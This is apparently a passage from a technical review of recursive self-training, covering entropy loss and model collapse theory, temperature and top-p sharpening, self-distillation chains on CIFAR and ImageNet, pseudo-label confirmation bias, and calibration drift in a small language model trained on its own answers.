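Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves the general version, which allows infinitely many possible outcomes. Without outside data, the distribution converges to a single, randomly chosen outcome. If some samples in each round come from a fixed outside source, the distribution matches that source on average in the long run, but it keeps fluctuating, with more noise than samples from the source alone would have. In the two-answer example, suppose each sample has a 10% chance of coming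 from a fixed 70/30 source. The average $p(1-p)$ then settles at about 0.13 instead of falling to zero. The outside source only preserves the original uncertainty and provides no information about which answers are right.

Keeping the old samples also limits drift. If the data starts with seven As and three Bs, and each new draw is added without replacing an old one, each draw makes up a smaller share of the data than the one before. The probability of A converges to a random value with mean 70% and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and the average $p(1-p)$ falls only from 0.21 to 0.19. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for models with many outputs. If the model samples exactly and its fitting errors average out, the total drift has finite variance, and a larger initial dataset reduces that variance.

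### The same argument for a trained network

Networks take gradient steps instead of copying the frequencies of their samples. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, extend the argument to this case. At step $k$ the model draws $m$ responses from its current distribution and moves its parameters by the average gradient times a step size $\eta$. The average gradient has expectation zero, so

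$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{k+1} \mid \text{history}] = \theta_k ,$$

which makes the parameters themselves a martingale. The probabilities stay put on average only approximately, with an error of order $\eta^2$.

Entropy enters through its shape as a function of the parameters. Suppose it is concave, or curves downward, along every line segment from $\theta_k$ to a point where the update might land. Moving an equal distance in opposite directions along a downward curve loses more on one side than it gains on the other. The expected entropy after the step therefore cannot exceed the present entropy. If the downward curvature along these segments is at least $\mu$, Huang and colleagues obtain

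$$\mathbb{E}[H_{k+1} \mid \text{history}] \le H_k - \frac{\mu\,\eta^2}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,F ,$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy at step $k$ and $\mathrm{Tr}\,F$ is the total variance of the gradient from a single sample.

The theorem's concavity condition always holds for the refitting loop, because entropy is concave as a function of the probabilities. The loop therefore loses entropy on average from any uncertain starting point. But a network changes its probabilities through its parameters, and entropy is not always concave in those. In the two-answer model with a score $z$, entropy is concave in $z$ only while A's probability is between about 18% and 82%. Outside that range, small random changes in the score raise expected entropy. The theorem applies only to steps where the condition holds, so it does not prove that every network must end at certainty.

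Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They used plain gradient descent without momentum, for two passes over the problems. Entropy rose at some steps but fell over the whole of training.

Reversing the training loop also lowered entropy in the long term, with occasional large drops outweighing more frequent increases. The ordinary loop amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response. The reversed loop gives every response a reward of −1, so each step makes the sampled response less likely. If confidence rose only because likely answers get reinforced more often, the reversed loop should raise entropy, since likely answers now get most of the penalties. The theorem instead predicts a decline in both cases, because reversing the steps leaves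 their mean at zero and their variance unchanged.

In the two-answer model, penalizing sampled answers can lower entropy on average. Suppose the model initially gives A a probability of 70%, so its entropy is 0.611 nats, and the step size is 1. With probability 70% the model draws A, the penalty lowers A to 63%, and entropy rises to 0.657. With probability 30% it draws B, the penalty raises A to 82%, and entropy falls to 0.464. The average entropy after the update is therefore 0.599. Rewarding the draws instead gives an average of 0.594.

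The reversed run is more informative because the usual explanation and the theorem predict opposite results for it. But the runs used one model and one random seed, so they provide little evidence about how fast other models would lose entropy.

### Why the drift is slow in practice

The ten-sample loop is severe because each round discards the old probability completely. Suppose training moves the probability only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the observed share. The random change is then $\lambda$ times as large, its variance $\lambda^2$ times as large, and the expected uncertainty shrinks by the factor

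$$1 - \frac{\lambda^2}{n} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and ten samples, each round removes 0.1% of the uncertainty instead of 10%, so halving the uncertainty takes about 690 rounds instead of seven. Ten of these rounds, each with fresh samples, remove only 1% because their random errors partly cancel. The bound for networks also has the square of the step size in the numerator and the number of samples in the denominator.

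Shared parameters pool the samples from different questions. In the extreme case, 100 of the 70/30 questions depend on one parameter and always have the same probability. Ten samples per question then give 1,000 samples for that parameter, and even a full refit removes only 0.1% of the uncertainty per round. The remaining drift moves all the questions together. Each run would end with either A on every question, for 70% accuracy, or B on every question, for 30%. The average accuracy over many runs would still be 58%. Real networks lie somewhere between this case and one where each question has its own parameters.

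Rare answers disappear sooner than common ones, but they also last longer when the sample is large. Suresh and colleagues prove that an answer with $c$ copies in the original data survives $k$ rounds with a probability of at least $1-e^{-c/k}$. With ten copies, that is at least 63% after ten rounds and 9.5% after a hundred. The number of rounds it takes to lose an answer is roughly proportional to how many copies it had at the start.

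In a run by Sumit and colleagues, the model fitted each exact sample once and its entropy stayed flat for five rounds. This result is compatible with the entropy theorem because the drift from sampling noise can be too slow to notice over a few rounds. By contrast, a consistent push in one direction doesn't cancel out with pooled questions or smaller steps.

### Sampling at a temperature below 1

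Many loops lower the sampling temperature to get more reliable answers, and this creates a consistent push. Sampling at temperature $T$ draws from probabilities proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If the next model fits those samples perfectly, its ordinary distribution is the old one at temperature $T$. With two answers, each round divides the log-odds by $T$, so after $k$ rounds

$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{1}{T^k}\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} .$$

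Zhang and colleagues state that successive temperatures multiply, for any number of options. Five rounds at $T = 0.8$ therefore have the same effect as one round at $T = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. A 70/30 split becomes 74/26 after one round at $T = 0.8$, 84/16 after three and about 93/7 after five. Always training on the most probable answer is the limiting case, $T = 0$, and reaches certainty in one round.

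This drift does not depend on sampling noise, so it would happen even with unlimited samples. Accuracy stays at 70% because A remains the top answer on every question, but confidence climbs to 93% and ECE reaches 0.23. A temperature of about 3 would restore the original probabilities, but no temperature can repair the ten-sample loop, because that loop has erased the evidence for A on 30% of the questions.

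As with softening, the effect on calibration depends on how the model's initial confidence compares with its accuracy. If A were the right answer to 93 of every 100 such questions, a model that gave A a probability of 70% would be underconfident, with an ECE of 0.23. Five rounds at $T = 0.8$ would make it perfectly calibrated, and further rounds would make it overconfident.

Training on sampled answers can flatten a model's distribution, though low temperatures, which sharpen it, are a common choice. At $T = 1.25$, the 70/30 split becomes 57/43 after five rounds.

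Marchi and colleagues show that an idealised loop that accumulates data still tends to concentrate on a few outputs below $T = 1$, and with a perfectly accurate fit it almost always ends with one. Above $T = 1$, the outputs it keeps producing become equally likely. Accumulation slows both changes because old data dilute each new sample. In a two-answer version at $T = 0.8$, the dataset has to double to raise the probability of answer A from 70% to about 73%. Adding a small amount of outside data does not prevent either change, but a large enough share can.

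### Truncation and repeated fitting

Language models often sample with top-p truncation. At each token, the sampler keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.95, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. If $p$ is 0.95 and two tokens have probabilities of 96% and 4%, the sampler always picks the likelier one, so the training target becomes 100/0. A 70/30 split stays the same because it takes both tokens to reach 95%.

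Truncation therefore removes the remaining uncertainty wherever the model is already nearly certain, and it affects more tokens as the model sharpens. It can also eliminate an answer that low-temperature sampling has already made rare. At $T = 0.8$, the 70/30 split would reach 96/4 in the sixth round, and a top-p setting of 0.95 would then remove B altogether.

Zhang and colleagues show that, for a discarded token, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score equals the token's current probability. Training therefore keeps lowering the score as long as the token has any probability, and the loss would reach its minimum only if the score went to minus infinity.

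Greater confidence can make sampled answers more accurate even when the model knows no more than before. In the two-answer example, a sampled answer is right 58% of the time at 70/30 and 67% of the time at 93/7. Zhang and colleagues found that one round of training on unchecked samples, drawn with altered temperature and truncation, raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 42.4% to 55.3% on a set of competitive programming problems. Adjusting the original model's sampling temperature got it only to 43.5%, so a uniform change of temperature doesn't explain the gain. They argue that truncation removes stray tokens where the code allows only one continuation and leaves several options where different approaches could work. The samples did not have to be good programs, since the model still reached 48.1% after training on samples drawn at temperature 2 without truncation, about 62% of which contained no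 usable code.

Fitting repeatedly to the same sample also sharpens a model. The zero-gradient identity requires that the sample come from the model being trained. The first step changes the model, so the identity no longer applies to that sample, and a second step on it pushes the model further in the same direction. Suppose there is one sample per question and each fit moves the probability a tenth of the way towards it. One fit removes 1% of the expected uncertainty. Two fits on two fresh samples remove 2%, because their errors are independent and can cancel. Two fits on the same sample move the probability 19% of the way and remove $0.19^2$, or 3.6%, of the expected uncertainty. With enough passes over one sample, the model becomes certain of it within a single round.

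The probability of each answer still stays the same on average in this simple model, so repetition sharpens the distribution by amplifying sampling noise. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening in their loop to fitting each answer twice and the rest to truncation.

### The contrast with soft targets

Fitting the full distribution removes the sampling noise. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an option's score is $p_k - q_k$, the new model's probability minus the target's. When a model starts from its own weights and fits its own distribution, this gradient is zero for every option on every question, so the weights don't change. Drawing more samples per question brings training closer to this case, since the noise falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples.

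Sampling alone does not cause the noise. Huang and colleagues compare ordinary fitting of sampled responses with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and training weights it by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher and student are identical, this weight is zero for every response, so every training step is zero, whereas individual steps in ordinary fitting are generally still nonzero.

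Sampling noise pushes the model at random towards different answers on different questions, while low temperatures and truncation favour the answers it already considers most probable. Repeated fitting to soft targets, by contrast, causes predictable shrinkage that lowers confidence.

Both kinds of drift can occur in one loop, which could make a model overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Suppose a penalty shrinks a classifier's scores as in the earlier kernel example, by a factor of 0.91 per round in the strong direction and 0.5 in the weak one, and the loop samples at $T = 0.8$, which multiplies all scores by 1.25. Without sampling noise, scores would grow by about 14% per round in the strong direction and fall by more than a third in the weak one.

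## Image classifiers followed over ten generations

Image classifiers are a good test of the softening that theory predicts when networks are repeatedly trained on soft targets. A classifier outputs a short list of probabilities, so the next network can train on all of it, and the networks are small enough to train ten or more times in a row. Most of the long runs use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. In one run, the networks kept improving over ten generations, while in others they improved and then got worse. The softness of the predictions seems to explain this difference better than the number of rounds.

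### Ten generations on soft targets

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, ran ten generations of self-distillation on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. Each network trained for 150 passes over the images. The first network trained on the true labels, and each later one trained only on its predecessor's predicted probabilities, at a temperature of 1. Test accuracy trended upward over the generations. The average entropy of the predictions on the training images also rose, meaning that those predictions became less confident.

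Zhang and Sabuncu also measured how widely the probability of the correct class varies across the training images, which they called confidence diversity, and found that it grew over the generations. Two networks can have similar average entropy even if one gives the correct class about 80% on every image and the other gives it 99% on typical images and much less on ambiguous ones. The second network's student can learn from its predictions which images are hard. The growth in confidence diversity alone does not prove that predictions for some images softened more than a uniform change of temperature would imply, because probabilities near 100% have little room to differ and any softening spreads them out at first.

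A student that copied its teacher exactly would make predictions no softer than the teacher's. Zhang and Sabuncu point to early stopping as the cause of the softening. The teacher usually gives the correct class nearly all of the probability, and a student that stops training slightly short of this target gives that class a little less. The next student is trained toward that lower value and also falls short of it.

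The evidence on calibration is indirect. Zhang and Sabuncu report the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p_y$ over the test images, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. It improved clearly, and they take this as a sign of better calibration. But higher accuracy can also improve this score, even when calibration gets worse. If a two-class model goes from 60% accuracy and 60% confidence to 80% accuracy and 65% confidence, its negative log-likelihood improves from 0.67 to 0.55, while its ECE worsens from zero to 0.15.

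Zhang and Sabuncu measured ECE only after a single generation. They used CIFAR-100, a set of bird photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, with two kinds of network and five repeats each. They mixed the true labels into the targets and set the temperature so that the correct class received about 85% of the probability on average. One generation lowered ECE in every case, so the original networks were probably overconfident, and the first few generations of the long chain probably improved calibration too. It is unknown whether ECE was still falling at the tenth generation or had started to rise.

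Deng, Wu and Shi (2021), in *Iterative Distillation for Better Uncertainty Estimates in Multitask Emotion Recognition*, distilled ensembles of networks that recognise emotions in face videos. They trained each generation of students to fit the averaged predictions of the previous generation. They report that several generations improved both recognition and uncertainty estimates, but for classification they too judge uncertainty by log-likelihood and do not measure calibration separately. Sumit and colleagues measure calibration over repeated rounds, but in a language model.

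### Chains in which accuracy falls again

Mobahi and colleagues tested their theory on longer chains in which, again, only the first network was trained on true labels. They mainly used ResNet-50 and repeated each chain ten times from new random weights. Accuracy on the training images, measured against the original labels, fell from round to round, while test accuracy rose at first and then declined. This pattern matches their theory. They believe they were the first to observe the decline in test accuracy, since earlier studies had stopped after one or two rounds.

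The two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

| | Ten-generation run | Chains that decline |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error or cross-entropy |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
| Training per round | 150 passes | Up to about 20 passes (CIFAR-10) or 82 (CIFAR-100) |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0001 (CIFAR-10) or 0.00005 (CIFAR-100) |
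| Test accuracy | Trends upward | Rises, then falls |

The choice of loss can't be the whole explanation, because Mobahi and colleagues saw a similar decline with cross-entropy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was also similar, although the same value can have different effects under the two optimisers. Training length is a more plausible cause. A student trained for fewer passes may match its teacher's predictions less closely, so each round would soften the predictions more and the chain would reach the harmful stage sooner. This is still a guess, because nobody has varied training length alone in these chains.

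The networks in the declining chains also had low accuracy. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) lists the earlier study's accuracies on CIFAR-10 as 80.5% for the first ResNet-50 and 81.3% after self-distillation. Its own ResNet-18, a smaller network, reached 95.6% before any self-distillation. The late decline might therefore come sooner, or be larger, in networks that start out poorly trained.

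Mobahi and colleagues do not report calibration, but their squared-error loss gives some evidence about it. This loss compares the network's probabilities with the labels, so it equals the multi-class Brier score up to a constant factor. On the training images with their original labels, the loss first fell and then rose, even though accuracy fell throughout. For a few rounds, the probabilities as a whole got closer to the labels while the top choice was wrong more often. Softening the probabilities can have this effect because it makes mistakes less confident. Later it also takes probability away from correct answers, and the score worsens. The network may behave differently on new images.

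A further experiment, with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, tested whether fitting the labels less closely produces the same effect. For each round, new networks were trained from scratch and stopped when their loss matched the self-trained network's final loss on the original labels. Their test accuracies differed from those of the self-trained networks under both squared error and cross-entropy. This agrees with the theoretical result that repeated fitting smooths more selectively than one loose fit.

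### One softer teacher instead of ten generations

If softening the scores is what helps, one round should be enough. For example, if each generation softened the scores as much as a temperature of 1.05 would, ten generations would be equivalent to a single temperature of $1.05^{10}$, or about 1.63, and a student could fit those softer probabilities in one round.

Zhang and Sabuncu trained one generation of students from a single ResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-100, varying only the temperature of the teacher's predictions. Higher temperatures raised the students' accuracy far above the best result of the ten-generation chain. Log-likelihood also improved at first, but it worsened as the temperature rose further, so it can worsen even within a single round. They conclude that running many generations is an inefficient way to soften and diversify the targets.

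Accuracy and calibration did not peak at the same temperature. In a further experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu measured ECE at each temperature, this time with the true labels mixed in at two weights. Students generally had a much lower ECE than their teacher. But at one of the weights, ECE became large when the temperature exceeded 3, probably because the targets were too unconfident. Accuracy was still very good at a temperature of 4, so choosing the temperature by accuracy alone would have produced a badly calibrated student.

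This softening occurs only if the student has to match the softened targets with its ordinary probabilities. The original method of distillation divides both the teacher's and the student's scores by $T$ during training. A perfect student then satisfies

$$\frac{z^{\text{student}}}{T} = \frac{z^{\text{teacher}}}{T},$$

apart from a constant added to all scores, so at a temperature of 1 it is exactly as confident as its teacher. Zhang and Sabuncu found that students trained this way had almost the same ECE as the teacher. Dividing only the teacher's scores produced the improvement. Two experiments can therefore both report "distillation at temperature 4" and have quite different effects on confidence.

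Targets are more useful when they are softer for the right images than when they are equally soft for all of them, even if the average softness is the same. Raising the temperature kept increasing the teacher's entropy, but confidence diversity, the variation in confidence across images, levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5, close to where the students' accuracy stopped improving. Zhang and Sabuncu also compared self-distillation with label smoothing, which spreads a fixed share of each label's probability evenly over the other classes. Both methods gave the correct class a probability of about 85% on average, but self-distillation was more accurate in every setting and generally had a much lower ECE.

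Zhang and Sabuncu also ran five-generation chains at temperatures of 2 and 3 and found that accuracy and log-likelihood closely followed confidence diversity. If every student copied its targets exactly, five generations at a temperature of 2 would divide the original scores by 32. In a two-class problem, that would reduce 99% confidence to 54%.

### Softer first teachers and true labels

Many self-training chains keep training on the true labels as well, which limits how far confidence can fall. *Training Deep Neural Networks in Generations* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2018) followed a 110-layer ResNet through born-again training on CIFAR-100.

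| Generation | Average top probability on training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.28% | 71.55% |
| 1 | 98.68% | 71.41% |
| 2 | 98.42% | 72.30% |
| 3 | 98.33% | 72.26% |
| 4 | 98.28% | 72.52% |

Confidence falls by 0.60 percentage points in the first round, then by 0.26, 0.09 and 0.05. It appears to be settling just above 98%, as one would expect from the theory of mixed targets. Test accuracy rises by about one point in total. The confidence figures come from training images, so they can't be compared with test accuracy to judge calibration.

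Yang and colleagues suspected that the first teacher put too much probability on its top class, so they trained one that spread probability more widely. Its loss includes a penalty on the gap between its top probability and the average of the next four. At their preferred setting, the loss is lowest when the top class gets 60% and those four share the rest. They wanted to preserve information about which classes resemble each other in a particular image, such as one of a cat that looks somewhat like a dog.

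The tolerant teacher's students were more accurate than an ordinary network, although the teacher itself was less accurate. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 69.5%. The tolerant teacher reached 67.5%, and its five generations of students reached 69.7%, 69.9%, 70.1%, 70.2% and 70.4%. On CIFAR-100, the best student in ten generations reached 73.7% with the tolerant teacher and 72.6% with a strict one. Both CIFAR-100 figures are somewhat inflated because the best generation was selected by its test accuracy.

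In these chains confidence should rise from one generation to the next. The labels have a weight of 0.6 and the teacher 0.4, so a student that fits the mixture exactly gives the correct class

$$p_{m+1} = 0.6 + 0.4\,p_m .$$

Starting from 60%, the probability goes to 84%, 94%, 97%, 99.0% and 99.6%. Yang and colleagues argue that this drift makes the teachers strict again, which is why accuracy stops improving and may decline after a few generations. In one of their runs, a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100 had a final accuracy of 75.0% as the tolerant teacher, then 78.7%, 78.4%, 79.0%, 78.5% and 78.4% over five generations. The small decline at the end may be noise. If their explanation is right, though, it happens because predictions become too sharp, unlike the decline in the chains without labels, where they become too soft.

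With strong networks, the gains beyond the first round are small and irregular. Pham and colleagues ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of network, with and without heavy image augmentation, and with three weights on the true labels. The first round improved average accuracy in 11 of the 12 settings. Later rounds mostly raised or lowered it by a tenth or two of a percentage point. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 95.9% in the first round, then fell to 95.7% in the second and 95.2% in the third.

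Pham and colleagues also question whether the chain is a good use of training time. Born-again networks are often combined into an ensemble that averages the outputs of all generations. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks trained independently from scratch was more accurate than a born-again ensemble at every label weight they tried. The difference shrank as the networks relied more on the labels and less on their teachers. The students' scores also moved closer to their teachers' with each round. Successive generations therefore probably share many mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent networks.

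### Pseudo-labels and rising confidence

Confidence tends to rise when a classifier is trained on its own top predictions as if they were correct. This is common in semi-supervised learning, where only some images have labels and the model supplies pseudo-labels for the rest. A hard pseudo-label assigns 100% probability to the model's top class. If 80% of these labels are right and the network learns to fit them all, it will be nearly 100% confident on those images but only 80% accurate, with an ECE of about 0.20. Further training on the same labels will barely change its predictions, because the gradient $p_k - q_k$ is close to zero once the prediction matches the pseudo-label.

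*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies confirmation bias, in which training on incorrect predictions makes a model more confident in them and more resistant to correction. Its method first trains a network on the labelled images alone, then continues training the same network on all images for up to 400 passes, updating the pseudo-labels after each pass.

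With 4,000 labelled images, the simple version of this loop had an error of 11.4% on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% on CIFAR-100. Adding mixup reduced these to 7.2% and 41.8%. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. With only 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the error with mixup was still 32.1%. A batch of 100 images then contained about one labelled image on average, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of labelled images per batch. The improvement from mixup is consistent with overconfidence being part of the problem, but error rates don't measure confidence, and mixup has other effects.

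Their pseudo-labels are actually soft, and they found that soft ones worked better than hard ones. The upward push on confidence comes partly from an extra term in the loss that penalises entropy. For two classes with log-odds $z$ and probability $p$, the slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

Reducing entropy moves $z$ away from zero, towards the class that already has the higher probability. If the soft target equals the current prediction, the ordinary loss has zero gradient and does not counteract this change. Soft targets therefore do not guarantee softer predictions, because another part of the loss can sharpen them.

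How well self-training works depends heavily on the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong. Mobahi and colleagues also ran chains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using the previous network's top choices as hard labels, and test accuracy improved. Their teachers had already been trained on the true labels of the same images, so few labels changed. In semi-supervised learning, many more can be wrong. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) finds that confirmation bias, measured by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, gets worse as the number of true labels falls. Most of the damage seems to happen early, and better pseudo-labels at the start lead to a better final model.

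Longer training can also slow the softening in loops that use soft targets, because it should bring the student closer to an exact copy, but in loops that use pseudo-labels it gives the network more time to memorise mistakes. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports an example with a model that labels emotion and emphasis in speech recordings. The pseudo-labels got worse when the model made 50 training passes between updates to them. In one emphasis task, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most consistent results, though three sometimes did better late in training.

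Restarting the weights is another possible safeguard. *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes a system that labels the charge states of ions and restarts from fresh weights after every round of pseudo-labelling, so that early mistakes do not persist in the network. As with any restart, those mistakes can still persist in the pseudo-labels.

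## Language models trained on all their own answers

A language model that trains on every answer it writes is much like a classifier trained on hard pseudo-labels, because each sampled answer counts as correct and nothing removes the mistakes. Most experiments on such loops have measured how varied the text stays or how well the model predicts human text. Sumit and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy, so the best evidence on calibration comes from their experiment, which ran five rounds with one small model. In their standard loop, accuracy hardly changed but the model became overconfident. Several remedies they tried made it underconfident instead.

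### Calibrating the starting model

In the standard loop, Qwen3-1.7B answers the 3,000 trivia questions in at most 32 tokens each, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. The 600 test questions are multiple-choice exam questions from Global-MMLU, so the test measures how training on trivia changes confidence on a different kind of question. Sumit and colleagues ran the loop with three random seeds.

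Language models tend to favour certain option letters whatever the question, so the researchers subtract each letter's average log-probability over the test set before measuring confidence.

Before any self-training, the model gets 57.3% of the questions right with a mean confidence of 96.3%. Its raw ECE is 0.391, nearly all of it overconfidence. Softening such a model's predictions lowers raw ECE, but sharpening them further hardly raises it, because mean confidence can rise by less than four percentage points.

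On 283 of the 600 questions, the model gives its answer a probability of at least 99.9999%. With only two options, a probability of 99.9999% would mean log-odds of 13.8. If self-training made every score 25% larger, the log-odds would rise to 17.3, but confidence would still round to 100% and raw ECE would stay the same. If one first divided the scores by 10.5, the same change would raise confidence from 79% to 84%.

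The temperature that calibrates the starting model averages 10.5 and lowers ECE on held-out questions to 0.074. In the tables below, calibration drift is the final model's mean confidence minus its accuracy at the temperature that calibrated the starting model.

### What changed in five rounds

| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 86.7% | 80.0% |
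| Raw ECE | 0.391 | 0.406 |
| Calibration drift | about 0 | +0.049 |

Accuracy fell by about four questions in 600, and the change in AUROC was within the noise in every seed. But on the calibrated scale, the final model had a mean confidence of about 62% and was right 57% of the time. Raw ECE rose by less than a third of the drift.

The answers at the top of the ranking also became less reliable. In the most confident fifth, which contains 120 questions, the starting model got 16 wrong and the final models got 24 wrong on average. Average precision, a measure of ranking that gives extra weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a statistically clear drop in all three seeds. AUROC largely fails to reflect this because it counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally. The extra mistakes matter to anyone who acts only on answers above some confidence threshold,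 and a new temperature can't reliably remove them.

Sumit and colleagues originally set out to test whether calibration gets worse in an earlier round than accuracy does. They wrote the test into their analysis code before the main runs and required a change of at least 0.02. One of the three seeds supported the hypothesis, and the other two were inconclusive because raw calibration error changed too little. Accuracy did not get worse in any run, so the experiment cannot show how many rounds separate the two failures. The researchers drew the distinction between a shift in temperature and a loss of ranking only after seeing the data, so it still needs confirmation on other models.

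### Where the sharpening comes from

Over four rounds, the average entropy per token on the model's own answers fell 60%, from 0.293 nats to 0.117. To find the causes, Sumit and colleagues removed truncation and the second pass over each answer, first separately and then together.

| Loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
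| Standard | 3 | 79.5% | 40% | +0.049 |
| No truncation | 1 | 85.6% | 54% | +0.026 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 3 | 88.1% | 60% | −0.003 |
| All answers, one pass | 3 | 94.4% | 79% | −0.017 |
| One pass, no truncation | 1 | 100.3% | 101% | −0.073 |

Truncation removed a larger share of the model's uncertainty as the model sharpened. It left the sampler only one possible token at 73% of positions with the starting model and at 90% after five rounds. The sampled text therefore kept 81% of the model's entropy at first and 64% by the end.

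Switching from two passes to one preserved more entropy than switching truncation off, and Sumit and colleagues conclude that repetition causes most of the sharpening. But a single pass also halves the number of training steps. Two passes over half the answers take the same number of steps as one pass over all of them, so comparing these runs separates the two effects. The standard loop loses 20.5% of its entropy per round, the loop with half the answers 11.9%, and the single-pass loop 5.6%. Somewhat more than half of the improvement therefore comes from training less, and the rest from not repeating answers.

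With a single pass and no truncation, entropy on the generated answers stayed flat, but the model became underconfident by 7 percentage points on the test questions. This run had only one seed. In the half-data loop, entropy on the generated answers fell by 40% while confidence on the test questions stayed calibrated. Entropy on the training answers is easy to monitor, but in these runs it was a poor guide to calibration on other questions.

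Sumit and colleagues suggest that a loop's effect on test confidence depends on the balance between two opposing effects. Fitting tokens that the model already predicts confidently sharpens its predictions, while giving more training weight to tokens it is unsure of softens them. This explanation is consistent with all their runs, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

### Overconfidence as an explanation of collapse

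Many proposed changes to these loops aim to prevent model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to mean that successive models first lose rare content and later converge on text that is little like the original data. One theory is that overconfidence drives this process.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, argue for this view. They show that a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B assigns clearly higher probabilities to the tokens of its own text than to those of unseen text, while the original model treats the two alike. They propose a truncated cross-entropy loss that ignores any token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9:

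$$\ell(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le 0.9, \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.9. \end{cases}$$

In each of their loop's six stages, the current model regenerates all the earlier training text, and they add a new portion of human text. They test knowledge by checking whether the model gives a true continuation of a training passage a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 50%, and they count a score below 75% as failure. With the new loss, the model takes 2.3 times as long to fail. The new loss also raised Llama's average benchmark score from 59.4% to 61.1% in the final stage with Wikipedia text.

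None of these tests compares confidence with correctness. High probabilities on a model's own text do not establish overconfidence either, because common decoding methods select probable text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to greedy sampling. Their results show that ignoring confident tokens can slow the loss of knowledge, but not how it affects calibration.

### Remedies that stabilise confidence or overshoot

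Sumit and colleagues tested the truncated loss and several other remedies in their own self-training loop, with three seeds each. Accuracy after five rounds was between 56% and 57% in every case.

| Loop | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth | Change in raw ECE | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 80.0% | +0.015 | +0.049 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | 83.1% | +0.005 | −0.019 |
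| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 83.1% | +0.014 | 0.000 |
| One pass | 0.727 | 84.4% | −0.001 | −0.017 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | 88.3% | −0.010 | −0.069 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | 90.8% | −0.034 | −0.132 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | 88.1% | −0.072 | −0.190 |

The truncated loss, a single pass, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its predictions, each kept the model close to calibrated, but none raised AUROC by a statistically clear amount. With the truncated loss, the entropy on the model's own answers still fell by about half in four rounds, so this loss stabilised test confidence but did not stop the generated text from sharpening.

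The focal loss belongs to the same family as the truncated one, but it reduces the weight of confident tokens gradually:

$$\ell(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p .$$

Training with the focal loss improved the ranking of answers, and the most confident fifth became more accurate than in the starting model, but confidence was 13 points below accuracy. The loss itself tends to produce underconfidence. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, it is generally not lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. With two options and $\gamma = 2$, a model that minimised it perfectly would assign about 69% to an answer that is right 90% of the time.

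Training on several answers per question also overcorrects, leaving the model underconfident. When two samples disagree, the model has to divide its probability between them, which preserves some of the uncertainty that a single sample would erase. Two exact samples per question improved the ranking about as much as the focal loss did but left the model underconfident by 7 points. Four exact samples left it underconfident by 13 points, in a run with one seed. Sampling theory predicts less random sharpening as the number of samples grows, but not this drop in confidence.

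Replacing half of each round's answers with the dataset's reference answers produced the largest overshoot in the table, leaving confidence 19 points below accuracy when measured from a calibrated start. Mixing in real data is a standard defence against collapse, and it improved raw ECE by 0.072, more than any other remedy here.

Reference answers also introduce information from outside the loop. Many of them probably contradict what the model would have written, which would explain why it became less sure of its own answers, with entropy on them nearly tripling over four rounds. Raw ECE improved sharply after the first round, then partly worsened. Sumit and colleagues attribute the worsening to renewed sharpening as the model refits the self-written half of the data.

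### Keeping only the confident answers

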